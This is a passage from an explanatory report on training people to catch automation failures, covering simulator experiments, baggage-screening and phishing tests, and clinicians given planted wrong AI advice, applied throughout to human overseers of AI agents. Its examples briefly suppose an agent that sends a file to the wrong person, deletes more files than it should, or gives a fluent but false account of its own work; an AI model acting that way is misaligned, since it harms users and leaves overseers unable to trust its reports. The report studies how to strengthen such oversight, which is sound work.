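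| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Share of relevant readings checked before a repair | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The difference at the first missed fault is very large, though the percentages seem to represent only 8 of 10 people in one group and 2 of 11 in the other. By the second missed fault, the difference had nearly disappeared. The students who had only been warned had by then seen the aid fail once, and they seem to have learned about as much from that as the others had from the training.

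On this evidence, experiencing failures in training mainly helps people avoid mishandling the first real one. That is very valuable if the first mistake would delete a customer database, but worth little if early mistakes do little harm. The benefit also depends on whether people find out about their mistakes. A student who overlooked a fault could see the cabin's readings drift far out of range, but an overseer whose agent has sent a confidential file to the wrong person may never hear about it, and would then stay as unprepared as the students who had only been warned.

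It is less clear how the training worked. The exposed students checked about a third more readings while the aid was silent, which could explain the benefit, but students who caught the first missed fault had not been checking significantly more than those who overlooked it. With so few people, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. The exposed students may also have been quicker to recognise an odd reading as a fault.

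The last row of the table is the most discouraging. About three-quarters of the students in each group accepted the wrong diagnosis, even though the exposed students had already worked through four misses by then, two in training and two in the test.

The students had reason to trust the aid's diagnosis, because every one they had seen until then had been correct. They had learned only that its alarm was unreliable. Bahner and colleagues think it is desirable for people to be able to trust one function while doubting another, and they recommend that training include failures of every function. They also mention an older experiment by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray in which distrust did spread from one function to another, so people may not always judge functions separately.

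A company could run into the same problem if its trainees practise with an agent that stops working without reporting an error. They may learn to check on the agent when it is quiet, but still believe it when it confidently gives the wrong reason for a server crash. The aid in AutoCAMS has only two functions. A general-purpose agent can write code, search files, send messages and summarise its own work, and nobody has established which of these an overseer would treat as separate functions.

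### One wrong diagnosis before another

If the effect is specific to the type of failure, an earlier wrong diagnosis should protect people against a later one. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automation* (2010) with 88 engineering students, the largest sample among the Berlin experiments described here.

All the students learned to manage faults by hand, passed a test of those skills and were warned that the diagnostic aid was reliable but not perfect. For half of them, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the working session. It then gave either 5 correct diagnoses over half an hour or 20 over two hours, followed by a wrong one. The other half had the same schedules without the early mistake. The table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis.

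| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| Earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

The overall difference is barely statistically significant. It would not have been significant if one more student who had experienced an earlier failure had made the mistake.

Nearly all of the difference comes from the students who met the final failure after half an hour. Among those who met it after two hours, the count was 3 against 2. The researchers found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses, and the groups are too small to show whether the protection faded or lasted.

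The record of clicks is better evidence that the effect lasted. Over the two hours, students who had seen the early failure checked 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. The gap did not close as the session went on. But students' trust ratings dropped sharply after the early failure and then recovered as the aid kept getting diagnoses right. Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that about 20 correct diagnoses made up for the one mistake. Students apparently kept checking the aid even after most of their trust had returned, so a trust questionnaire may be a poor way for a company to decide when its overseers need a refresher.

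The researchers did not report a false alarm rate (how often students rejected correct diagnoses), so the early failure might just have made students readier to reject any diagnosis. That is less likely because the students who saw the failure checked more of the evidence that could show whether a diagnosis was right. Someone who is just generally suspicious can reject a diagnosis without checking. These students also took no longer than the others.

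### Looking without seeing

Eleven of the 88 students followed the aid's final wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed to see that it was wrong. The other five had opened them all and accepted the diagnosis anyway.

Manzey and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which 42 students each worked with one of three versions of the aid. Eighteen of them followed a wrong diagnosis, although 11 of those 18 had checked everything they needed to. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of 14 students who worked without any aid identified it correctly.

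Students who caught the mistake spent much longer on each reading once the readings contradicted the aid, while students who missed it kept their earlier pace. Before the failure, the two groups' speeds were indistinguishable.

In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided whether to accept the aid's final diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Five students had checked all the readings and still followed the aid, and four of them couldn't report the readings correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the actual flow had been much lower, and the fourth couldn't recall how two of the readings compared. The fifth knew that the evidence contradicted the aid but couldn't clearly explain why he had followed it. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, four had trouble remembering what they had checked.

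Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. They think these people kept up the checking routine they had learned in training but had stopped paying attention to the results. That fits the timing data well. But if the aid's diagnosis had been right, the nitrogen flow should have been normal, so the three students who remembered a normal flow may have seen what they expected to see, or filled in their memory afterwards from the diagnosis they had just accepted. The students answered the questions after making their decision, so their answers can't show which explanation is right.

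It is still uncertain how common the effect is. In the earlier experiment with missed alarms, only about 20% of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked all the relevant readings, compared with 11 of 18 and 5 of 11 here. Each figure comes from a small number of people, and the experiments didn't all define a complete check the same way.

Even at the lowest of these figures, a record of what someone opened is poor evidence of what they took in. A course that rewards people for opening every file may teach them to do so without taking in the contents. It might work better to have trainees write down, before they open a log, what it should contain if the agent's report is true. They would then have something specific to compare the log with, although the Berlin experiments did not test this method.

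### A test one week later

In every Berlin experiment described so far whose timing is clear, people encountered the final failure within hours of the first. In an experiment published in 2016, the test came a week after training. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process control task with an automatic system for repairing faults. For one group the system was completely reliable, for another it sometimes missed faults, and for a third it detected faults but sometimes misdiagnosed them. In the test, everyone spent three hours working with a system that failed in both ways.

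People who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when the system gave a wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues had found the same problem on the day of training. Such training might even increase the bias. A trainee whose system misses some faults but diagnoses the rest correctly repeatedly sees that its diagnoses are right. That could teach people to watch the system closely while it reports no fault and to relax once it gives a diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues found no sign of this harm, since students who had seen failures in training followed the wrong diagnosis about as often as those who had not. Still, the possibility is a good reason to include more than one kind of failure in a course.

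Wrong diagnoses also led to many more errors than missed faults did. The Berlin students showed a similar tendency, with 74% following the wrong diagnosis and far fewer overlooking the second fault that the automation missed. This is possibly because an operator given a wrong diagnosis has to notice that the readings contradict it, while one working without help starts from the readings alone. Language models are very good at producing plausible explanations, and an agent that breaks something will often give a fluent account of what it did. Wrong explanations therefore probably deserve more of an overseer's training time than faults the agent doesn't report.

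The different kinds of training left people with different levels of trust in the system, but these differences disappeared during the test a week later. This only partly weakens the case for failure exposure, because the Berlin students kept checking after their distrust had faded. But it suggests that a course can't rely on people staying wary, since a few hours of new experience with the system can replace that feeling.

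### Can training prevent automation bias?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That claim is puzzling given these results, because Manzey was one of the paper's two authors. In the same year, he and his colleagues wrote that direct experience of failures "may provide an effective countermeasure" to complacency and automation bias.

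The two statements are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate". Exposure never eliminated the errors. Two of the 11 students who had seen misses in training overlooked the first missed fault in the test, and 2 of the 44 who had met a wrong diagnosis followed the next one. But the evidence doesn't show that training makes no difference. A fall from 80% to 18% would be worthwhile if it held up outside the laboratory.

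The claim about instructions has more support. All the students in the Berlin experiments heard an explicit warning, yet in one experiment 80% of those who got only the warning overlooked the first fault the automation missed. The warning may have helped a little, but it clearly wasn't enough, as with the drivers on the test track.

However, the case for failure exposure rests on very few people. The experiments described here analysed 24, 23, 88 and 45 participants, and the two clearest reductions in errors come from the same laboratory. The participants in the Berlin experiments, which analysed 23 and 88 people, were engineering students roughly in their twenties who received a fixed payment and had first used the system only days before. Manzey and colleagues consider such students fairly similar to real operators. They are more concerned that habits which take months or years to develop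 on the job had only a few hours to develop in the laboratory.

Failure exposure could affect professionals more or less than students. Professionals know their systems better, which should make contradictory evidence easier to recognise, but they have also seen their automation work thousands of times. Researchers still disagree about whether another well-known laboratory finding, that people cope worse with failures of more highly automated systems, holds for experts in realistic simulators. Until someone repeats the failure exposure experiments with experienced operators, it would be unwise to assume that the effect will be the same size for them.

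The failures were also far more common than they would be in an overseer's work. In the experiment with missed alarms, the aid failed on 2 of 10 faults in training and 3 of 14 in the test. The longest run of correct diagnoses in the experiment with 88 students was 20, and a coding agent can take 20 sound actions in a few minutes. Both experiments tested people who had seen a failure recently and met another fairly soon, so they can't show whether anyone would still be checking after ten thousand sound actions.

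Checking also took unusually little effort. Students in the experiment with three versions of the aid still checked less as checking became harder. They made 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex, which they could confirm only by intervening in the system. Those with the most automated version, which carried out repairs automatically once they had confirmed the diagnosis, were the most likely to skip that intervention. To verify an agent's work, an overseer may have to run a query, reproduce a bug or ask a colleague. Failure exposure might have less effect on checks like these, which can take ten minutes, than on checks that take one click.

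The task would allow a longer delay between training and testing. *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention* (Sauer, Hockey and Wastell, 2000) used a simulated spacecraft life-support system to study how well people retain a complex skill. The missing experiment would expose one group to automation failures and only warn the other about them, then present both with an unannounced failure six months later. It would need a few hundred participants, because at an error rate of 20%, groups of 22 would make only a few mistakes to compare.

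More recent work with AI systems gives a reason to count false stops in any such experiment. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested whether people would rely on an AI system more appropriately after debugging it, which drew their attention to its weaknesses. The results did not support the researchers' hypotheses. People tended to overestimate themselves and underestimate the AI, and the researchers warn that presenting a system's weaknesses may lead people to rely on it too little, though they don't conclude that debugging is useless. Looking for a system's faults is also a different experience from having it fail in the middle of a job, as happened in the Berlin experiments. But the AutoCAMS researchers concentrated on people who accepted too much, so they could have missed people who accepted too little.

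The early failure in the experiment with 88 students happened during the working session, after a practice trial in which the aid gave only correct diagnoses. The students had no reason to think of the failure as an exercise, so the result is weaker evidence for a separate course of simulated failures and somewhat better evidence for letting people experience an occasional failure on the job.

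## Planted failures in daily work: baggage screening and phishing tests

Airports and companies already use planted failures to train people and to measure how often they notice a threat. Airport software adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of passengers' bags. Companies send their staff fake phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to steal passwords or install malicious software.

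### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to it in 2005 with an experiment in which people searched artificial images of baggage. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of the images contained a target as when 50% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which misses rose from 10% to 30–40% or more.

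The problem seems to be worse for extremely rare targets. In a baggage-search game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Experience does little to prevent the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) linked it to cancers missed in breast screening in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, and *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals fail to detect rare fake IDs.

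When targets are rare, people need more evidence before they report one (a higher criterion), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) changes little. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people's criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). The difference in sensitivity was 0.13, and its interval included zero. The true shift in criterion is probably smaller than 1.8, because smaller studies found larger shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data, but it would have to be far smaller to change the conclusion.

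A stricter criterion for stopping bags can be sensible. Suppose a screener misses 10% of weapons and stops 10% of harmless bags. The screener then becomes more reluctant to stop bags, but no worse at telling the two apart, and now misses 35% of weapons and stops about 1.5% of harmless bags. If 10 bags in 1,000 contain a weapon, the old threshold gives 1 miss and 99 false alarms, while the new one gives 3 or 4 misses and about 15 false alarms, so total errors fall from 100 to about 18. The new threshold is worse only because missing a weapon is much worse than searching a harmless bag.

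Some misses have simpler causes. A person who has answered "no target" fifty times in a row may do it again before taking in the image. Chen and Howe note that letting people correct their last answer can remove these slips in easy searches, but not in difficult ones. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute misses mainly to lapses of attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on an experiment with 60 people. If they are right, sensitivity should fall as well, because people who aren't paying attention are worse at telling a gun from a harmless item. The pooled studies show no clear sign of that, so mind wandering is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

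### Short bursts of frequent targets

In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find more rare targets, including making them answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only one of the seven worked, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

In that experiment, participants practised on 300 baggage images, half of which contained a target. They then searched 1,000 images without feedback, and 2% of these contained a target. Among these images, the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images in which half contained a target, and gave feedback during the bursts. Participants no longer missed more of the rare targets than of the frequent ones. However, Chen and Howe report that false alarms also rose and d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had only made people more willing to report a target.

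Two later studies with professionals were more encouraging. One tested cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer, and the other tested airport screeners. The bursts again made people readier to report a target, but d′ rose too. Chen and Howe suggest that rarity lowers sensitivity for only some kinds of image, and that bursts can reverse the loss where it occurs. They also warn that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

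Spreading the planted targets through the work might avoid that problem. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 images, 10% of which contained one. In one version, the researchers scattered 50 extra images containing a T among the others and gave feedback only on the extra ones. Students found more of the real targets, and the scattered images worked about as well as a single concentrated block.

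Average false alarm rates stayed below 2.2%, so Becker and colleagues conclude that sensitivity (d′) improved. That may be right, but a change in criterion (c) can be hard to detect when false alarms are this rare. A rise from 1% to 2% is easy to miss in an experiment, yet it affects d′ and c much more than a rise from 20% to 21%.

Chen and Howe's own experiments found less benefit. In a breast screening task, they compared having two people read each image with having one person read each image and using the time saved to add images that always contained a target. The workload was the same, but the added images raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. The second method increased both hits and false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity. Because the comparison was with double reading, it doesn't show that planted images are useless for someone who works alone. The groups were also small,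 and the participants weren't radiologists.

Planted targets also have to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues had people search for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared among the planted images. In one of the 2007 experiments, seeing a water bottle in 44% of images did not help people find a rare gun. Similarly, the Berlin students had learned to watch for missed alarms but still accepted wrong diagnoses.

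Planting enough targets would be difficult in practice. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that planted images work by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone doesn't explain the benefit. Their 50 extra images raised prevalence from 10% to 25%. If only one bag in 1,000 contained a weapon, an airport would have to add about 110 planted weapon images for every 1,000 bags to reach even 10%. Few workplaces could plant failures that often, and the laboratory results are little guide to what one planted failure a month would do.

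Feedback can make the effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found that people became more reluctant to report rare targets if they got feedback after every image. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn how rare targets are. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, people who had judged images of skin lesions with rare targets and feedback were still more reluctant to report a target in the next set. An overseer gets similar feedback from every job that an agent finishes without trouble. Giving people feedback only on planted failures, as the successful experiments did, avoids adding to it.

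### Fictitious weapons in real luggage

Airports call their version threat image projection. The software inserts a previously recorded X-ray image of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports the weapon, the system immediately reveals that it was fictitious. The software also records each screener's hit rate (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). At many airports, under a European Union regulation, screeners whose rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

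The average hit rate at the European airport in the study was 88%. Fifty-one of its screeners rated how realistic 600 of the images were. They judged 34% unrealistic, either because the weapon looked wrongly placed or because no terrorist would have hidden it there. In one example from earlier interviews, a gun lay on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of the images of weapons among loose items in a tray to be unrealistic, compared with 8% of the images of weapons in bags.

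Such weapons are probably easier to spot than real ones, so an 88% hit rate likely overstates how many real weapons screeners would catch. Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* reports that airport security failed to stop 95% of dangerous items in a 2015 internal test by the US Department of Homeland Security. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different countries and an item can get through a checkpoint for reasons other than a misread X-ray. But the gap is large enough that an airport shouldn't take a high projection score as proof that its security works.

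The scores are more useful for comparing screeners with each other. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite evidence that people who do well at spotting projected weapons also do well on a certification test. An airport making these comparisons should also count how many ordinary bags each screener stops, to get a false alarm rate.

Showing that projection helps screeners find real weapons is much harder, because there are too few real weapons to compare detection before and after an airport introduces the system. The case therefore depends heavily on laboratory experiments like those of Wolfe and Becker, which suggest that projection should help if the images resemble real threats and appear often enough. If the images don't resemble real threats, screeners may learn to look for signs of the software instead, such as a gun that seems to float at an odd angle. None of the nine screeners in the interviews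 had noticed noises or delays that gave a projected image away. The ratings, however, could reveal only flaws that people recognised consciously, and people may also respond to flaws they can't describe.

### Phishing tests with 19,789 employees

In a typical phishing test, a company sends staff a fake email, and anyone who clicks on its link lands on a page that explains the mistake and gives tips for next time. Security companies call this embedded training because it takes place during normal work.

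The most informative test of the practice is *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025). It covers 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American health system, who received one fake email in each of eight months in 2023. The health system randomly assigned them to five groups of about 3,950. Employees who clicked got a different kind of lesson in each of four groups and saw only an error message in the fifth.

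Trained employees had a click rate 1.7 percentage points lower, or about 17 fewer clicks per 1,000 emails. The difference was statistically significant, but the choice of email mattered far more than the training. The table shows six of the ten emails.

| Subject of the email | Clicked, no lesson | Clicked, four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Login problem | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
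| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.7% to 7.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

A company that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June would see its click rate fall from about 31% to 2%, even if nobody had learned anything. Several earlier studies that reported large benefits tracked click rates over time without an untrained group for comparison, so emails that were easier to spot could explain some of their results.

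Few employees received much training. In a typical test, only about 10% of recipients clicked, and the rest saw no training. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. So roughly 2 or 3 in every 100 employees finished a lesson in a given month. People completed their first lesson about as often as later ones, so repetition doesn't seem to have been the problem. Ho and colleagues think employees had other work to do. In one laboratory study with better results, volunteers spent 15 minutes on their training.

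People who completed an interactive lesson that asked questions about an example email had 19% lower odds of clicking in later phishing tests than people who got the same kind of lesson but never finished one. People who finished a static page of advice did no better than those who closed it. Ho and colleagues take this as some evidence that the interactive lesson taught something, because if finishers were just more careful people, they should have done better in both groups. But finishing the interactive lesson required answering every question, so it may have selected for unusually careful people. Only an experiment in which nearly everyone finishes the lesson could settle the question.

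Employees also had to take a separate security course every year. Those who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months before. Because everyone was supposed to take the course, there was no untrained group for comparison, so the course could have had a benefit that never faded. That seems unlikely, since earlier studies found that what people learn from such courses usually fades within months.

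### Other workplace experiments

In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Daniele Lain, Kari Kostiainen and Srdjan Čapkun sent eight simulated phishing emails to about 14,000 employees of a large organisation over 15 months. Employees who got a page of advice after clicking were more likely to fail later tests than those who got no training. An earlier, smaller randomised study by Deanna Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference after three rounds of emails.

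Some studies do report benefits. Ho and colleagues describe an analysis of 19,000 employees in which Hossein Siadati and colleagues concluded that training helped people recognise persuasive phishing emails. That analysis estimated the effect with a statistical model rather than a randomised trial. Lain and several colleagues found a small improvement in a later experiment, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), but trained employees did no better than those who only received an email warning of consequences if they failed again. Delaying the lesson until people were under less time pressure worked as well as showing it immediately, and rewards did not help.

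The randomised workplace experiments suggest that the web page of advice usually shown after someone clicks has an effect somewhere between slightly harmful and slightly helpful. They provide less evidence about the effect of planted failures. In Ho and colleagues' study, even the comparison group received a fake email every month, so the experiment tested whether a lesson after clicking helps, not whether receiving the emails keeps people alert. To test that, a company would have to send one group no fake emails for several months and then test everyone with the same email.

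Click rates also measure detection incompletely. Someone who doesn't click may have recognised the trick or may not have opened the email. An employee who never clicks a link would get a perfect score while ignoring genuine requests from colleagues. None of the click rates shows whether training made people better at distinguishing phishing from genuine emails or only more suspicious.

### Why the two kinds of test may teach different things

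Airport screeners can get feedback when they spot a planted item, which teaches them what a correct detection looks like. Phishing tests usually train only the people who click, so they miss people who will click on a later email. At UC San Diego Health, 56% of employees clicked at least once in eight months, and hundreds of them avoided the first seven emails before falling for the eighth.

The person's main job also matters. A screener is already looking for weapons when a projected one appears, and the feedback is about the image on the screen. An office worker who clicks on a fake email is usually trying to finish something else, so the lesson interrupts that work. An overseer who watches an agent full-time is more like the screener, while a developer who approves its commands between other tasks is more like the office worker.

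Phishing tests also differ in frequency. One phishing email a month is probably too few to make threats seem common, though it does remind people that phishing exists. The 2024 study suggests that much of the benefit may come from such reminders. If so, a short warning could provide that benefit more cheaply.

A phishing test can also succeed when only some employees notice the email. *Phishing in Organizations* found that employees' reports were an effective and practical way to detect attacks. If a few people report a suspicious email quickly, the security team can act before most of their colleagues have seen it. Tests might be more useful if they gave people practice at reporting. However, Ho and colleagues did not measure whether their training improved reporting, and they warn that more reporting would also bring more false reports.

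### The cost of testing people without warning

Unannounced tests can harm employees. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which simulated phishing increased stress, lowered employees' confidence in their own abilities or contributed to fatigue with security warnings. In other studies, employees told interviewers that they liked the chance to practise and stay vigilant. Those interviews were voluntary, so people who resented the tests may have been less likely to take part. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* found that simulated phishing could also lead to misunderstandings and overconfidence.

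Phishing tests may also damage trust between staff and their employer. The most effective emails in Ho and colleagues' study were about vacation policy and the dress code, which employers really do email staff about. An employee who has fallen for one may hesitate over the next genuine message from human resources, and the click rate doesn't measure such false alarms.

Consequences for poor scores can make this worse. UC San Diego Health assured staff that their results would not affect their employment, while airport screeners can temporarily lose the right to screen bags. That gives screeners a strong reason to pay attention, but also a reason to learn the software's quirks or to stop more harmless bags.

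Planted failures can affect behaviour even when people know they are being used. Chen and Howe told participants that they were adding many fake targets and explained why, since a hospital couldn't realistically hide this from its radiologists. People still became readier to report a target. An organisation could likewise tell staff that it runs such tests, why it thinks they are worthwhile and what it does with the results, and keep only the timing and content of the tests secret.

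## Clinicians given wrong advice by AI

Researchers have also planted errors in the AI advice given to doctors, mostly to measure how often doctors follow the wrong advice rather than to train them to catch it. Like an agent's overseer, these doctors have to judge a machine's proposal and are responsible for the result. But a doctor usually judges one recommendation at a time, while an overseer has to follow a long chain of actions.

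### Radiologists and a pretend AI

Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale that helps decide what care a patient gets next. With each image, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. RSNA, an American radiology society, described the experiment in 2023, and Sánchez (2026) gives the results in a review, *Augmentation or erosion?*.

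| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images that came with an incorrect suggestion. Sánchez warns against expecting an effect this large in a clinic, because incorrect suggestions were far more common than in systems that hospitals use and no patient's care depended on the answers. The table also doesn't show how accurate radiologists were without suggestions, so part of each gap in accuracy may exist because correct suggestions helped them, not because incorrect ones misled them.

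In a smaller study, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI failed to flag, they found a median of 71% without it and 39% with it. These misses were omission errors, often on cases the readers could have got right unaided.

Wrong flags may do less damage than missing ones. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* quotes researchers who advise companies to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false alarms. The Berlin students, however, were misled more often by wrong diagnoses than by missed faults. The effort of checking might explain the difference. A radiologist can look at a marked spot in seconds, but Sánchez argues that checking a fluently written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No study has tested that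 explanation directly. If it is right, checking an agent's written account of its own work would be more like checking the diagnosis than looking at the marked spot.

### Doctors with 20 hours of training

An obvious remedy is to teach AI literacy, meaning an understanding of what AI systems can do, where they fail and how to question them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, later published in *NEJM AI*, reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors in the trial had taken a 20-hour course on the abilities of language models, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

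Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

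*Trust or Verify?* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025) used a preregistered plan to score doctors' reasoning as well as their final answers. Doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, their top choice and sensible next steps. Those who got only sound AI advice averaged 84.9%, and those who got some flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 points.

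Only three of the six cases in the second group contained errors. If the scores average over all six and the loss came entirely from those three, doctors lost about 28 points on each.

The course didn't make these doctors immune to wrong advice, but it may still have helped them a lot. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained doctors, so it couldn't measure the course's effect. The course prevented almost half of the loss if untrained doctors would have lost 25 points, but achieved nothing if they would also have lost 14.

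No group worked without the chatbot either, so the 14 points may combine the harm from wrong advice with the benefit the other group got from right advice. That benefit was probably modest. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 50 doctors scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. But the doctors and cases were different, so this is only a rough guide.

The course also didn't expose doctors to failures as the Berlin experiments did. To enter the trial, doctors needed hands-on practice in writing prompts and evaluating content, so they had probably seen a chatbot make mistakes. But they did not need to have followed a chatbot's mistake, discovered it and reviewed how it happened. The trial is therefore evidence about courses that explain errors, but provides little evidence about courses in which trainees are misled by errors and then discover them.

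### Would a human adviser have misled them too?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have replied that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. Qazi's trial can't rule this out, because no group got the same errors from a person. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received identical wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

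If the objection is right, lessons about how language models work may be irrelevant, and people mainly need practice at checking advice. That would help course designers somewhat, because such practice wouldn't go out of date with every new model. Wrong AI advice would still be as much of a problem, because an agent can produce far more proposals in an hour than a colleague can, and it often sounds equally sure of all of them.

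The same group has since tested changes to what doctors see on screen rather than to their training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) again gave doctors trained in using AI six cases, with errors in three of the recommendations. Some of the 72 doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on ratings from three language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

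That is a useful gain for something that takes no training time. But the traffic light is another automated aid that can be wrong, and doctors who get used to it might stop checking whenever it is green.

### A simulated intensive care ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) studied 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward at Imperial College London. Each doctor reviewed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The ward had a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the nurse.

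The doctor first examined the patient and chose hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor then saw doses presented as an AI's, which the researchers had made up, and could revise the prescription. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the AI's recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically, which is very close to the decision an agent's overseer makes.

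Of the 228 recommendations, 76 were unsafe and 152 were safe. Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe ones and 29% of the safe ones, or roughly 63 and 44. Using the formulas for sensitivity and criterion:

d′ = z(83%) − z(29%) = 0.95 − (−0.55) = 1.50

c = −½[0.95 + (−0.55)] = −0.20

The doctors could tell dangerous proposals from safe ones fairly well, and they leaned slightly towards stopping. They caught a far larger share of the dangerous proposals than Anthropic's testers did.

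The unsafe doses were extreme, though, which helped the doctors. For example, the AI might recommend a large increase in a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using extreme doses may have inflated the share of unsafe recommendations that doctors stopped. A dose that was too high for a particular patient but not extreme would have been harder to catch, as would an agent's command that deletes slightly more files than it should.

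The doctors were also under no time pressure. They had about seven minutes per patient and no other patients to worry about, so the experiment left out one of the main causes of complacency. They knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on new patients, which may have made them warier.

The doctors' most important advantage may have been that they had already chosen their own doses. The 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses worked looked more at the AI's screen after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one, but not more at its explanations, the chart or the monitor. They seem to have noticed that the AI's dose was far from their own without investigating further. An overseer who doesn't know what the agent's next command should be can't make that comparison.

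Some of the 44 refusals of "safe" advice (29%) were probably reasonable disagreements, because sepsis has no agreed correct dose and the doctors' own first prescriptions varied widely even when they had the same information. But disagreement can't easily account for all 44, because the researchers had explained beforehand that disagreeing with a dose was different from thinking it dangerous enough to stop.

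Refusing this many safe recommendations would be hard to sustain outside the simulator. If 10 in every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors would, at the same rates, stop about 8 of those 10 and 287 of the 990 safe ones. That is about 35 false stops for each correct one. Doctors would probably become more reluctant to stop anything, as people do when they search for rare targets.

The paper's abstract gives a more flattering comparison: doctors rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. The 92% includes doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion, but the 29% does not. Doctors asked for help after 36% of the safe recommendations. Including those requests would raise the 29% to between 36% and 65%, depending on how often doctors both rejected a safe recommendation and asked for help with it. Asking for help is often sensible, but it takes up a senior doctor's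 time even when the recommendation is safe.

In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted a recommendation they had been about to stop. An overseer in a real team may also face a colleague who wants the job finished.

### Cadets and the public

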